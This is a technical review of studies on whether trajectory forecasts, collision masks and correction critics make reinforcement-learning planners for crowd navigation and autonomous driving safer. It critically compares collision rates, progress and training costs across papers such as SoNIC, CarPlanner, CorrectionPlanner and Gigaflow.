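SoNIC gives the policy the error radius as an input alongside the predicted positions. It also uses the radius during training to help define zones around people that the robot should stay out of. The zones extend 0.25 m around each person's body and out to the error radius around each of their next two predicted positions. The robot's intrusions into these zones may total at most about 0.16 m per episode on average. The training algorithm enforces this limit with a penalty weight that rises while intrusions exceed the limit and falls while they are below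 it.

Yao and colleagues trained each of their own versions with three random seeds and tested them in three crowds. The first matches the training conditions. In the second, 20% of people can walk at up to 2 m/s, a third faster than anyone in training. In the third, people follow the social force model, moving as if attracted to their goal and repelled by other people.

| Planner | Collisions, training conditions (% of episodes) | Collisions, rushing people (%) | Collisions, social force (%) |
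|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' published policy | 13.2 | 28.1 | 7.5 |
| GST forecasts | 7.3 ± 1.5 | 25.8 ± 1.3 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |
| GST forecasts and error radius | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 23.0 ± 4.3 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty for intrusions | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 0.6 |
| SoNIC with constant velocity | 3.7 ± 1.2 | 12.8 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 0.8 |
| SoNIC with GST | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 12.8 ± 4.0 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

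Adding the error radius as an input lowered collisions by 1.4 points under the training conditions. With three runs per version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so the benefit is uncertain. Replacing the fixed penalty with SoNIC's limit had a clearer benefit, lowering collisions by 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.5 points.

SoNIC's robot was also more cautious. Its successful trips took 17.5 s, compared with 13.5 s under the fixed penalty, and its path was a fifth longer. A larger fixed penalty might have produced similar caution and safety. It is also unclear how much calibrating the zones matters. If zones with one constant radius worked equally well under the same limit, the uncertainty estimate would not be preventing the collisions.

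The choice of predictor again made little difference. SoNIC's collision rate was 0.8 points lower with GST than with constant velocity, about one standard error, and the two versions had the same average rate when people rushed. Yao and colleagues suggest that their method, which estimates the uncertainty of predictions, makes up for the simpler predictor's weaknesses. But Liu and colleagues found a similarly small gap without estimating uncertainty, so the simpler predictor may just be adequate for these crowds.

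The test with rushing people doesn't show that bad forecasts caused the additional collisions. A constant-velocity predictor uses each person's current speed, so fast walking doesn't degrade its forecasts as it might those of a network trained on slower people. Yet SoNIC's collision rate more than tripled with that predictor. Even with perfect forecasts, a robot limited to 1 m/s would have less time to get out of the way of someone walking at 2 m/s, and the policy would still not have been trained to do so.

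SoNIC still had about half as many collisions in this test as the planner with GST forecasts alone, although its collision rate was more than four times as high as in the training conditions. Every planner in the table uses a predictor, so the results don't show whether forecasts become less useful, or even harmful, when people change their behaviour.

In *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space* (2024), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a low-speed autonomous vehicle to drive among pedestrians. Accounting for uncertainty in the forecasts made the vehicle's collision rate 40% lower than that of a leading model that ignores it, and its minimum distance from people 15% greater. According to Yao and colleagues, the reward also encourages the vehicle to stay out of the uncertain area around each forecast. As with SoNIC,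 some of the gain may therefore come from wider safety margins.

With real pedestrians, the error of a forecast can depend on what the robot does next, an effect that Yao and colleagues' main tests exclude. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recalculate the uncertainty for each planned robot motion, but their planner doesn't use reinforcement learning.

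### When lower forecast error fails to bring safer movement

Several studies with other kinds of planner have compared forecast error with safety more closely. Most use model predictive control, which doesn't learn from rewards. The planner computes the best motion for the next few seconds, carries out the first part and then recomputes.

*SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) combined one such controller with four predictors. Three were neural networks, and the fourth, constant velocity, assumed that people keep their current speed and direction. One of the networks, the group's own Joint Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion (JMID), forecasts everyone's movements together so that the forecasts are consistent with each other. In 500 simulated crossings of a narrow corridor with three pedestrians, the robot arrived within 30 s every time with JMID and 95% of the time with constant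 velocity.

Better forecasts helped the robot get through the corridor, but they didn't help it avoid people. With constant velocity, the robot stopped completely more than three times as often, while collisions were slightly less frequent, at 0.005 per second compared with 0.006. Over an average trip, both rates come to about 0.04 collisions. The design of the controller had a larger effect on collisions. A simpler controller that treated constant-velocity forecasts as fixed, whatever the robot did, had 0.018 per second.

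Samavi and colleagues then ran 240 trials with a real robot and one to three people. With two or three people, the robot took the shortest and quickest routes when it used JMID, even though JMID didn't consistently have the lowest displacement error. The robot spent the least time within 0.45 m of anyone when it used the constant-velocity predictor, which was the least accurate. But people also made larger detours around the robot in those trials, so they created some of the extra distance themselves.

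The usual way of scoring forecasts may explain part of the mismatch. On recordings of real pedestrians, AgentFormer, one of the other networks, had the lowest error when each person was scored separately on the best of 20 forecasts. JMID had the lowest average error when everyone's forecasts had to come from the same sample. A robot passing between two people needs a forecast of where both will be in the same future, and scoring each person separately doesn't measure the accuracy of that joint forecast.

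Poddar and colleagues found no significant benefit from a more accurate predictor when they tested a real robot in a 3.6 m by 4.5 m space. With three cooperative people, the average displacement error was 0.26 m for Social GAN with 20 samples and 0.39 m for constant velocity. Neither the smallest distance to a person nor the travel time differed significantly. But the experiment had only 10 or 20 trials per predictor in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

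The advantage in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. Poddar and colleagues' charts show the error for only the closest of the 20 samples, and the averages they report probably do too. With a single sample, Social GAN was less accurate than constant velocity when a person walked straight ahead regardless of the robot and when a person suddenly turned back.

In traffic, a predictor's speed can matter as much as its accuracy. Tran and colleagues varied the computing time for their two conventional planners. The more sophisticated planner runs the predictor repeatedly while it searches through possible futures. In real time, its driving score was 0.75 with a constant-velocity predictor, which takes a thousandth of a second, and 0.62 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long. With 30 times as much computing time, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75. Extra time made no difference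 to the simpler planner, which runs the predictor only once per step. A reinforcement-learning policy that takes forecasts as an input also needs them only once per step, so a slow predictor should handicap it less, provided that the predictor finishes before the next decision.

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, also found that higher accuracy on recorded data doesn't always improve driving. They paired learned, constant-velocity and oracle predictors with two optimisation-based planners in nuPlan. In some cases, networks with up to 86% fewer parameters led to equally good or better driving. They also consider consistency between successive forecasts important, whereas Tran and colleagues found it only weakly linked to driving performance. The two studies used different planners, and Bouzidi and colleagues replayed recorded traffic, while the road users in Tran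 and colleagues' simulator react.

How a predictor is trained can affect collisions even when it makes little difference to a single forecast. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that makes the model continue from its own earlier forecasts. The two methods gave comparable results when the model made a single six-second forecast. When the model updated its forecast as often as possible, the second method led to 17% to 35% fewer collisions, depending on the dataset. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that error measured during driving is a better guide than error on a fixed dataset.

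Displacement error can mislead in the same way when it measures the ego vehicle's own planned path instead of forecasts of others. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports tests in which plans from episodes that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median distance 1.2 m) than plans from completed episodes (2.0 m).

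Reinforcement-learning policies may depend less on forecast accuracy than these other planners. An optimising controller acts on the forecasts it receives, unless its designers have built in a safety margin or a correction. A policy trained with a predictor encounters its mistakes throughout training, and can learn to leave more room where the forecasts are often wrong. This could be another reason constant velocity did so well in the crowd experiments. The policy would also be adapted to that particular predictor, so switching to a more accurate one later might not help, and might even cause collisions until the policy had adjusted. Liu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each predictor, so their results don't cover such a switch.

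## Rejecting or revising actions that are predicted to end in a collision

A filter removes an action from the planner's options if the forecast shows it leading to a collision, whatever the policy has learned so far. This can prevent crashes that a policy would cause early in training. But a false alarm also blocks a safe action immediately, whereas a penalty in the reward only discourages it over many training steps. The policy also can't learn to ignore the filter where forecasts are often wrong, as it could if it received the forecasts as an input.

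*Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* reports the most direct test of such a filter. Yiou Huang trained a planner to turn left, go straight and turn right at intersections in the SMARTS simulator.

### Twelve subgoals and a one-second forecast

The planner has two policies, a decision-maker and a motion planner, both trained with PPO. Once per second, the decision-maker picks one of up to 12 subgoals. Each subgoal is a position and heading within 20 m on one of the ego vehicle's possible routes, and neighbouring subgoals are 5 m apart. The motion planner then steers towards the chosen subgoal, choosing one of six small movements every 0.1 s.

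Before each choice, a collision-prediction module tests every subgoal in three steps:

1. A neural network receives the subgoal, a map of the drivable area, and the recent motion and possible routes of the ego vehicle and its five nearest neighbours. It predicts where all of them will be at ten moments over the next second.
2. A geometric test checks whether the ego vehicle's predicted outline overlaps another vehicle's.
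3. If it does, the module masks the subgoal by adding −10⁸ to its score.

The decision-maker then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ + mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ + mⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the policy's score for subgoal i, and mᵢ is −10⁸ if the module predicts a collision for that subgoal and 0 otherwise. Three subgoals with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the module predicts a collision for the first, the probabilities become 0%, 73% and 27%.

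The decision-maker receives the same histories, routes and map as the predictor, so the mask adds no new information. It can still help by blocking risky subgoals that an imperfectly trained policy would sometimes choose.

One second is a short prediction horizon. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 s and 12.5 m to stop, so a warning one second before it reaches a stationary obstacle comes too late for it to stop. At 4 m/s it could stop in time. The module therefore suits slow traffic, or conflicts that the ego vehicle can resolve by slowing a little.

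### Results with and without the module

Huang tested each version with 50 traffic patterns per manoeuvre, or 150 episodes in total.

| Planner | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no subgoals | 22.0 | 28.7 | 43 |
| PPO, no subgoals | 47.3 | 31.3 | 47 |
| SAC-Discrete, no subgoals | 74.0 | 10.0 | 15 |
| Subgoals, no collision prediction | 81.3 | 11.3 | 17 |
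| Subgoals, constant-velocity forecasts | 88.0 | 8.7 | 13 |
| Subgoals, learned forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's subgoal | 91.3 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Full planner | 94.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

Adding the module reduced collisions from 17 to 5, with the two-level structure unchanged. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, so the choice of test episodes is unlikely to explain it. But Huang doesn't mention repeating the training, so a lucky training run could account for part of it. Episodes that ended in neither success nor a collision also fell, from 11 to 3, so the planner didn't reduce collisions by failing to arrive more often.

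Even without collision prediction, the two-level structure reduced collisions from 47 with ordinary PPO to 17. But SAC-Discrete, a different learning algorithm, had 15 collisions without subgoals, so the structure may mainly have made up for PPO's difficulties with this task. Huang didn't try the mask on a planner without subgoals.

Constant-velocity forecasts reduced collisions only from 17 to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the learned predictor there were 5 collisions, about two standard errors fewer than with constant velocity. This advantage is larger than in Liu and colleagues' pedestrian crowd, as one would expect at an intersection.

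The decision-maker's reward contains no penalty for collisions, which could make the module seem more valuable than it is. The decision-maker earns 3 points for reaching the destination, 0.5 for reaching a subgoal in time, and 0.05 per metre of distance to the chosen subgoal, minus a constant. A subgoal 20 m away earns 0.75 points more than one 5 m away. Only the motion planner loses a point for a crash, and Huang stops training it after 500 of the 2,000 episodes.

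From then on, the only policy still learning has an incentive to choose distant subgoals, and its only penalty for a crash is the loss of the rewards it misses. The 11.3% collision rate without the mask is therefore not surprising. Giving the decision-maker its own collision penalty might have achieved some of the same improvement without a predictor.

### Early training and situations with no safe option

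The full planner also learned faster. Its success rate passed 70% by episode 500, when the planners without subgoals were still below 40%. But the mask first became active after episode 800, so forecasting can't have caused this early lead. The two-level structure is the more likely cause.

In principle, a filter can act from the first training episode because it changes the choice of action directly. GP3Net's policy, by contrast, had to learn by trial and error what the patches on its future maps meant. Nageshrao and colleagues' spacing rule could act from the start because it needs no training.

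A predictor that learns alongside the policy can't be used this early, because its first forecasts are practically arbitrary and a mask based on them would block safe subgoals and allow dangerous ones. In this planner, the predictor must also learn how the ego vehicle will move towards each subgoal, which is difficult while the motion planner is still changing. Huang therefore froze the motion planner after episode 500, trained the predictor on the driving that followed, and waited another 300 episodes before applying the mask. As a result, the planner trained without the mask for the first 40% of its training. A predictor trained in advance on recorded traffic could have shortened the period without the mask.

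Masking risky subgoals from the beginning of training also has a drawback, because the policy gets little experience of their consequences and may come to depend on the mask. Nageshrao and colleagues countered this by storing each rejected action with a collision penalty. Huang reports no test in which the planner trains with the mask and then drives without it, so it is unclear how much the policy itself learned about avoiding crashes.

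A mask also needs a rule for when every option leads to a predicted collision. In the formula above, all the scores then fall by the same 10⁸, which cancels out, so the planner chooses each option with the same probability as it would without a mask.

In practice, the result may be worse because PyTorch, which this planner uses, stores numbers in single precision by default. Near 10⁸, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would all round to −10⁸ once 10⁸ is subtracted, making the three subgoals equally likely. The planner would then choose at random in the most dangerous situations, unless Huang added a safeguard that the paper doesn't describe. A sensible safeguard would be to pick the subgoal with the latest or mildest predicted collision.

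### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

Most of the predictors in the earlier experiments make one forecast of the surrounding traffic, whatever the ego vehicle is about to do. That forecast can be wrong when other drivers respond to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 6 m/s, could merge 12 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. If the other driver doesn't brake, the cars collide after 3 s. But this driver will brake at 2 m/s² as soon as the ego vehicle moves over, so after 2 s both cars are travelling at 6 m/s, 8 m apart.

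If the predictor does not account for the ego vehicle's plan and forecasts that the other car will continue at 10 m/s, the filter rejects the merge. The ego vehicle waits, so the other driver has no reason to brake and continues at 10 m/s. The forecast therefore has zero displacement error, even though it caused the planner to miss a safe gap. A predictor conditioned on the plan makes a separate forecast for each option, so it can predict braking if the ego vehicle merges and steady speed if it waits.

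Such a predictor can also be too optimistic. In recorded traffic, people often pull out because they see the other driver already slowing down. A predictor trained on these recordings may learn that braking usually follows pulling out, and then forecast braking by a driver who hasn't noticed the ego vehicle. Huang's predictor learns from the planner's own choices instead, which should include some risky choices in the 300 episodes before the mask starts. Once the mask is active, the planner no longer tries the subgoals that the mask rejects. A false alarm may then persist, because the planner never collects the data that would correct it.

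The intersection results are only a weak test of whether it helps to condition forecasts of other vehicles on the planner's subgoal. The planner had 7 collisions without conditioning and 5 with it. Conditioning lowered the displacement error, but it can't change the forecasts much over a 1 s horizon, because a driver who starts braking at 2 m/s² ends up only 1 m further back than one who doesn't brake.

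Predicted reactions can also help train a predictor. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) use a model that predicts the ego vehicle's own path, which the vehicle then follows. The model learns by imitating human drivers, without reinforcement learning. Ordinary, open-loop training uses only recorded situations. In closed-loop training, the model also drives in simulation and learns to return to the human driver's path after its own errors move it off course. About half of the surrounding vehicles react to it by following a second network's predictions, while the rest replay their recorded movements.

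With a new forecast every second, closed-loop training lowered the collision rate over six-second drives from 2.74% to 2.00% on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. This 27.0% drop is the largest relative reduction on that dataset. At a dense Frankfurt intersection in the DeepScenario recordings, the rate fell by 79.5%, from 10.13% to 2.08%, and at three other intersections it fell by between 42% and 71%. The comparison is between two predictors, so these figures show the value of training a predictor well and don't measure the effect of adding one to a planner.

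Much of the Frankfurt improvement also comes from removing collisions that frequent updates had caused. When the open-loop model made a single forecast and followed it for all six seconds, it collided in 1.43% of drives, fewer than the closed-loop model with updates every second. On nuScenes, most of the gain didn't require reactive traffic, since closed-loop training in pure log replay already lowered the collision rate to 2.24%. Yadav and Meisen also ran all their tests in log replay, where no other driver can yield, so the tests can't show whether the model learned to handle a merge like the one above.

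### CarPlanner: training and checking plans in predicted traffic

CarPlanner, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues introduced in *CarPlanner* (2025), uses forecasts both as simulated traffic for training and as a check on finished plans:

1. A predictor, trained in advance on the nuPlan recordings and then frozen, forecasts the paths of all surrounding road users for the next 8 s.
2. The policy plans the ego vehicle's path through this predicted traffic, one position per second. During PPO training it loses reward for departing from the human driver's path, for collisions and for leaving the drivable area.
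3. On the road, the policy produces up to 60 candidate paths by combining 12 speed ranges with as many as five routes.
4. A set of rules scores the safety, progress and comfort of each candidate in the predicted traffic. The planner combines this with a learned score and follows the best path. If no candidate is safe enough, it makes an emergency stop.

Making an emergency stop is better than ignoring a collision warning, but it doesn't always prevent a collision. In one test scene, a pedestrian who had almost finished crossing turned back. A rule-based planner made an emergency stop but still hit the pedestrian. CarPlanner avoided the conflict by setting off slightly earlier.

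Predicted traffic makes training much faster. CarPlanner trained on 70 million samples in 12 hours (1,632 per second), while a planner trained on ScenarioNet, a conventional simulation platform, took three and a half days for 8 million (26 per second). A predictor can therefore help reinforcement learning just by speeding up training, even if the finished policy never uses a forecast. CarPlanner's driving score was 94 out of 100 and the ScenarioNet planner's was 56, but the two planners differ in far more than the source of their traffic.

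None of the ablations removes the forecasts. The closest one removes the penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. Removing them lowered the collision score from 99.2 to 97.5, where 100 means no collisions. If each collision reduces a scenario's score to zero, that is about two collisions in 261 scenarios with the penalties and six or seven without them. But the penalties may not have needed a predictor, because the recordings contain what the other road users did. An imitation-trained version with a similar collision term also scored 99.2.

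The policy may also learn to look less far ahead than the 8 s horizon of the predicted traffic. Zhang, Liang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.1, so a collision two seconds after a decision counts for only 1% of its full penalty. They found that training over longer horizons improved driving and training on single steps gave poor results. But they didn't test the planner without the final check, so most of the protection against distant collisions could still come from that check.

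CarPlanner avoided collisions no better than the rule-based planner by Dauner and colleagues, which uses constant-velocity forecasts. On a benchmark of 318 scenarios, CarPlanner scored slightly worse on collisions (96.4 against 97.0) but better on progress (95.4 against 92.7).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also trained a version in predicted traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. Its collision score was 96.9, or roughly eight collisions, compared with 99.2, or roughly two, for the version with non-reactive forecasts. The planner had learned to act as if pedestrians would yield, and in one scene it drove forward and hit them.

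This looks like a case of the excessive optimism described above, but the test used log replay, in which pedestrians can't yield. Such a test puts a planner that has learned to rely on cooperation at a disadvantage, even if its expectations are realistic. Running both versions in reactive traffic would be a fairer comparison, but the paper reports a score there only for the non-reactive version, which scored 91.1, slightly below the rule-based planner's 91.6.

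### CorrectionPlanner: proposing another action

*CorrectionPlanner* (March 2026), by Yihong Guo and colleagues, revises a dangerous action instead of choosing from the options that remain. Every half-second, the planner goes through the following loop:

1. The policy proposes one of 1,024 short movements.
2. A collision critic, a network trained on simulated drives, estimates whether the movement will lead to a collision within 2.5 s.
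3. If the critic's score exceeds 0.75, the planner adds the movement to a list of rejected proposals. The policy then makes a new proposal that takes the whole list into account.
4. After at most five corrections, the planner carries out the latest proposal, even if the critic would reject it too.

The policy learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A frozen predictor generates the traffic, in which vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The policy's reward is the share of the human driver's progress that it achieves, or −1 if it collides.

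| Version | Collisions, Waymo (%) | Progress, Waymo (%) | Collisions, nuPlan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without correction | 2.21 | 94.98 | 2.39 |
| Trained with correction, switched off in the test | 2.20 | 95.02 | 2.45 |
| Trained without correction, rejected movements drawn again | 2.09 | 94.18 | 2.39 |
| Trained without correction, best of ten paths | 2.14 | 94.21 | 2.37 |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68 | 94.23 | 2.04 |

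Turning on correction lowered the same trained policy's collision rate by 24% on the Waymo recordings and 17% on nuPlan. This comparison is unusually clean because differences between training runs can't affect it. Sampling error is also small. If Guo and colleagues used all 44,096 Waymo validation scenarios, the drop of 0.52 percentage points on Waymo is more than five standard errors.

Most of the improvement depends on the policy learning how to revise a rejected movement. When the planner just drew another movement from the same probability distribution, the collision rate fell only to 2.09%. Guo and colleagues explain that the new movement tends to resemble the rejected one. Showing the policy only its last rejected movement gave a rate of 2.01%, compared with 1.68% when it saw all of its rejected movements.

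All of these versions receive the frozen predictor's forecast of where other vehicles will be one step later, so the table doesn't show what happens without forecasts. The critic doesn't output trajectories either, only a judgement about collisions. A more informative experiment varied how far ahead the critic looks:

| Critic's look-ahead | Collisions, Waymo (%) | Progress, Waymo (%) |
|---|---|---|
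| 0.5 s | 2.19 | 96.53 |
| 1.5 s | 1.97 | 94.99 |
| 2.5 s | 1.68 | 94.23 |
| 3.5 s | 1.63 | 91.42 |

With a look-ahead of half a second, the planner collided about as often as it did with correction switched off. It could still revise its actions, but the warnings came too late to be useful. This is good evidence that anticipating collisions helps a planner trained partly by reinforcement learning, although it doesn't show that the planner needs explicit trajectories to anticipate them.

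### Making a cautious filter less cautious

Older work started from filters that were already safe but intervened too often. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, calculated the set of situations in which another car could force a collision, whatever the ego vehicle did. When the ego vehicle reaches the edge of this set, a safety controller takes over. The traditional calculation assumes the worst case, in which the other driver might swerve or accelerate as hard as the car allows, and this makes the set so large that the controller keeps interrupting normal driving.

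Li and colleagues used a forecast to narrow down what the other driver might do. They sorted human driving into six modes, such as left turn or deceleration, each with its own range of acceleration and turning. If the forecast indicates a left turn, the controller guards only against movements typical of left turns. The calculation takes hours, so they did it in advance for each mode, and the vehicle switches between the stored results. Their planner didn't use reinforcement learning.

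The simulations covered three encounters at a T-junction and three at a roundabout, with 10 or 20 trials each. Without a safety controller, the two cars came within 1 m of each other in 55 trials. The worst-case controller reduced this to two trials, and the controller with forecasts reduced it to four. The forecasts therefore didn't make driving safer than the worst-case controller did, but they reduced the ego vehicle's average deviation from its planned path by 15% to 37% in five of the six encounters. In the sixth, the controller steered towards the kerb to avoid the other car, and a second controller for avoiding kerbs then pushed the ego vehicle further off its route.

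These results come from ideal conditions, with only two cars, an ego vehicle aiming for 2 m/s, and another driver who follows the forecast exactly. They still help explain why studies can find such different benefits from prediction. Without the module, Huang's planner has no protection against collisions when it chooses a subgoal, so adding forecasts mainly prevents crashes. A worst-case controller already prevents nearly all crashes, so adding forecasts to it can mainly reduce unnecessary interventions.

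### Safety and progress

A low collision rate means little if the vehicle hardly moves. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained CarPlanner with only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, the vehicle mostly stayed still, because each plan starts from a safe position and any movement adds risk. It scored 33 for progress, compared with 95 for the full version, and its collision score was also worse, at 95.7 compared with 99.2.

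*CorrectionPlanner* shows the trade-off in finer steps by varying the threshold of its collision critic. At 0.75, the critic detects 74% of collisions, and about a third of its warnings are false. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises detection to 93%, but about four in five warnings are then false. The planner's collision rate falls from 1.68% to 1.47%, about one fewer crash per 480 drives, while its progress drops from 94% to 78%. At 0.80, the critic gives few false warnings, but its warnings come only about a second before the collision, and the collision rate rises to 2.00%.

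A milder version of the trade-off appears in the Policy World Model (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *From Forecasting to Planning*), which was trained without reinforcement learning. The model first learned to continue driving videos, using up to 1,747 hours of front-camera footage from YouTube. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to describe the scene in words, generate the next video frames and output a path close to the human driver's. It predicts future camera images, so other vehicles' movements are only implicit in its predictions.

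Zhao and colleagues varied the number of future frames that the model generates before it plans. On nuScenes, generating ten frames, a little under a second of video, lowered the share of planned paths with a collision from 0.13% to 0.07%. Without the video training, however, the forecasts were poor, and generating ten frames raised the collision rate from 0.90% to 1.26%.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans in traffic that doesn't react, forecasting ten frames raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.0 to 98.6 and the score for keeping enough time to a possible collision from 94.1 to 95.4. Progress fell from 82.4 to 81.8, and each plan took 0.85 s to compute instead of 0.57 s. Zhao and colleagues infer that forecasting makes the model more conservative. The safety gain and the loss of progress are both small. To test whether forecasting improves safety beyond the effect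 of added caution, they could have made the version without forecasts slightly more cautious, until it also scored 81.8 for progress, and then compared collisions.

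## Driving policies that have no separate trajectory predictor

Some reinforcement-learning policies rarely collide in simulation even though they have no forecasts, no filter on their actions and no penalty for predicted collisions. The lowest collision rates come from self-play, in which one policy drives every vehicle and learns from all of their experience. As *TerraZero* (2026) explains, the surrounding traffic then improves along with the policy, so training becomes more demanding without anyone designing harder scenarios. Adding a predictor to such a policy may seem pointless.

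### A day of self-play on one graphics processor

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policy on 10,000 street scenes from the Waymo recordings. Each scene lasts 9 s and supplies the road, the starting positions and the destinations. The policy replaces up to 64 drivers in each scene. Training took 24 hours on one graphics processor. The paper gives two figures for the number of training steps, one billion and two billion, which equal about three and six years of driving at ten steps per second.

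The 0.44% collision rate on unseen scenes includes many vehicles that start right beside their destination. Among vehicles that must drive more than 2 m, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. A 0.5% risk every 9 s is about one collision per 30 minutes of driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge is far worse than human driving.

Collision rates are highest at intersections, on fast roads and in crowded scenes, where vehicles have to let each other pass. Better forecasts might help there, but the time limit also encourages risks, because a vehicle with a distant destination has only 9 s to reach it and may try to squeeze past the others.

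Cornelisse and colleagues also compare their policy with two models that generate vehicles' paths by imitating recorded human driving. They describe these models as colliding in 5% to 6% of scenarios, and calculate that self-play reduces collisions and road departures at least 15-fold. That comparison may mix units, because the policy's 0.44% is a share of vehicles. About 9% of its test scenes contained at least one failure of some kind.

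Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test their single-frame policy with past frames or with a predictor.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight CARLA maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors for variety. They used PPO to train the policy on a trillion steps, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs.

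At each step, the policy receives the size, position, heading and speed of up to 20 nearby road users within 200 m. It doesn't receive their accelerations or destinations, and it has no memory of earlier steps, so it would have to treat the braking car and the cruising car in the first section's example alike.

Gigaflow deliberately makes other road users hard to predict. It varies the weights in their rewards, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Up to 5% occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. Random braking cannot be forecast from past motion, so the policy has to learn to leave enough room for it.

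How often the trained policy collides depends heavily on who else is on the road:

| Test | Other road users | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Long self-play drives | Copies of the policy, set to drive cautiously | One collision or road departure per 3 million km |
| Waymax (recorded Waymo scenes) | Rule-based cars on recorded paths | 187 in 44,097 scenarios |
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars, pedestrians on recorded paths | 15 in 1,118 scenarios |
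| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Scripted cars and staged hazards | 0.08 with vehicles and 0.02 with pedestrians, presumably per km |

The self-play result is better than the human benchmark of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, but the conditions are unusually favourable. Every vehicle follows the same cautious policy and makes 15 decisions per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the noise in the vehicles' dynamics and made the vehicles appear slightly larger to the policy, which adds a safety margin. In Waymax, each scene covers less than 100 m, so the policy collided at least once every 24 km.

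Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all the Waymax and nuPlan collisions. In 78 of the 187 Waymax cases, the ego vehicle already overlapped another road user, usually a pedestrian, at the start. They attribute another 104 to the benchmark's own cars, for example when one swerved into the ego vehicle. They consider the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault. They attribute all 15 nuPlan collisions to errors in the data or to other road users.

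If these judgements are right, a predictor could prevent very few of the remaining collisions. But whether a planner can avoid a swerving car depends partly on how early it predicts the swerve. A predictor that uses past frames might detect the first sideways movement early enough to make some of the 104 cases avoidable. It still could not predict random or physically implausible swerves.

On nuPlan, the Gigaflow policy avoids collisions about as well as PDM-Hybrid, a planner that Dauner and colleagues built around constant-velocity forecasts. The Gigaflow policy scores 98.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions and PDM-Hybrid scores 98.1, a difference of about three scenarios. The two planners differ in almost everything else, so their similar scores don't show that forecasts are useless to either.

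### What a predictor could still add

These results show that a policy can work without a predictor in these simulators, but not whether adding one would help, because neither group reports training the same policy with a predictor. If a policy already avoids nearly every avoidable collision, a predictor can hardly lower its final collision rate, but it might reduce the training needed to reach that rate.

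In one test of Gigaflow's policy, a blockage forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, 20 times as many as in GP3Net's comparison, the vehicles still left their lanes and crashed. By a billion steps they avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes, and they merged reliably only after 100 billion. A predictor could therefore help after 5 million steps of training but make no difference after a trillion.

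A trillion steps may not be necessary, however. The planner in *CaRL* (2025), trained with PPO, scored 93.1 on nuPlan after 1 billion samples, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow's. The two needed similar computing power because Gigaflow simulates much faster. Running a predictor for every vehicle at every step takes time that could otherwise go into more training. A fair comparison would therefore give planners with and without a predictor the same computing budget as well as the same number of steps.

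A predictor might also allow the policy to drive less cautiously. A policy that can't tell which cars are about to brake has to leave room behind all of them. With good forecasts, it could keep a smaller gap behind cars that are unlikely to brake. The benefit would be faster progress rather than fewer collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't test a version with forecasts, so their results can't show whether this happens.

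Human traffic is a harder test than self-play because the policy hasn't practised with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may drive unlike people and fail to coordinate with them safely. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a similar training approach intended for eventual real driving in Tartu, Estonia, but its policies didn't perform as well as Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's policy did well in scenes that started from recorded human traffic, but rules controlled the other cars after that. A predictor trained on human driving might help more on real roads than in traffic where every car runs a copy of the policy.

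### PlanRL, Roach and CaRL after less training

Policies without a predictor collide much more often when they train for less time. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their planner and Roach for at most 10 million steps each in CARLA. PlanRL's policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, and a formula turns these into a smooth path for the next second. The policy does not forecast other vehicles' motion, but its input includes their positions over the last 1.5 s, so it has some of the history that the self-play policies lack.

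Lim and colleagues also tested the published version of CaRL, and added an emergency-braking rule to Roach and PlanRL. The table gives collisions with vehicles per kilometre, with the spread over three random seeds:

| Planner | Six towns | Dense traffic, Town 1 | Dense traffic, Town 2 | Success rate, six towns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 0.94 ± 0.29 | 59 |
| CaRL | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.42 | 39 |
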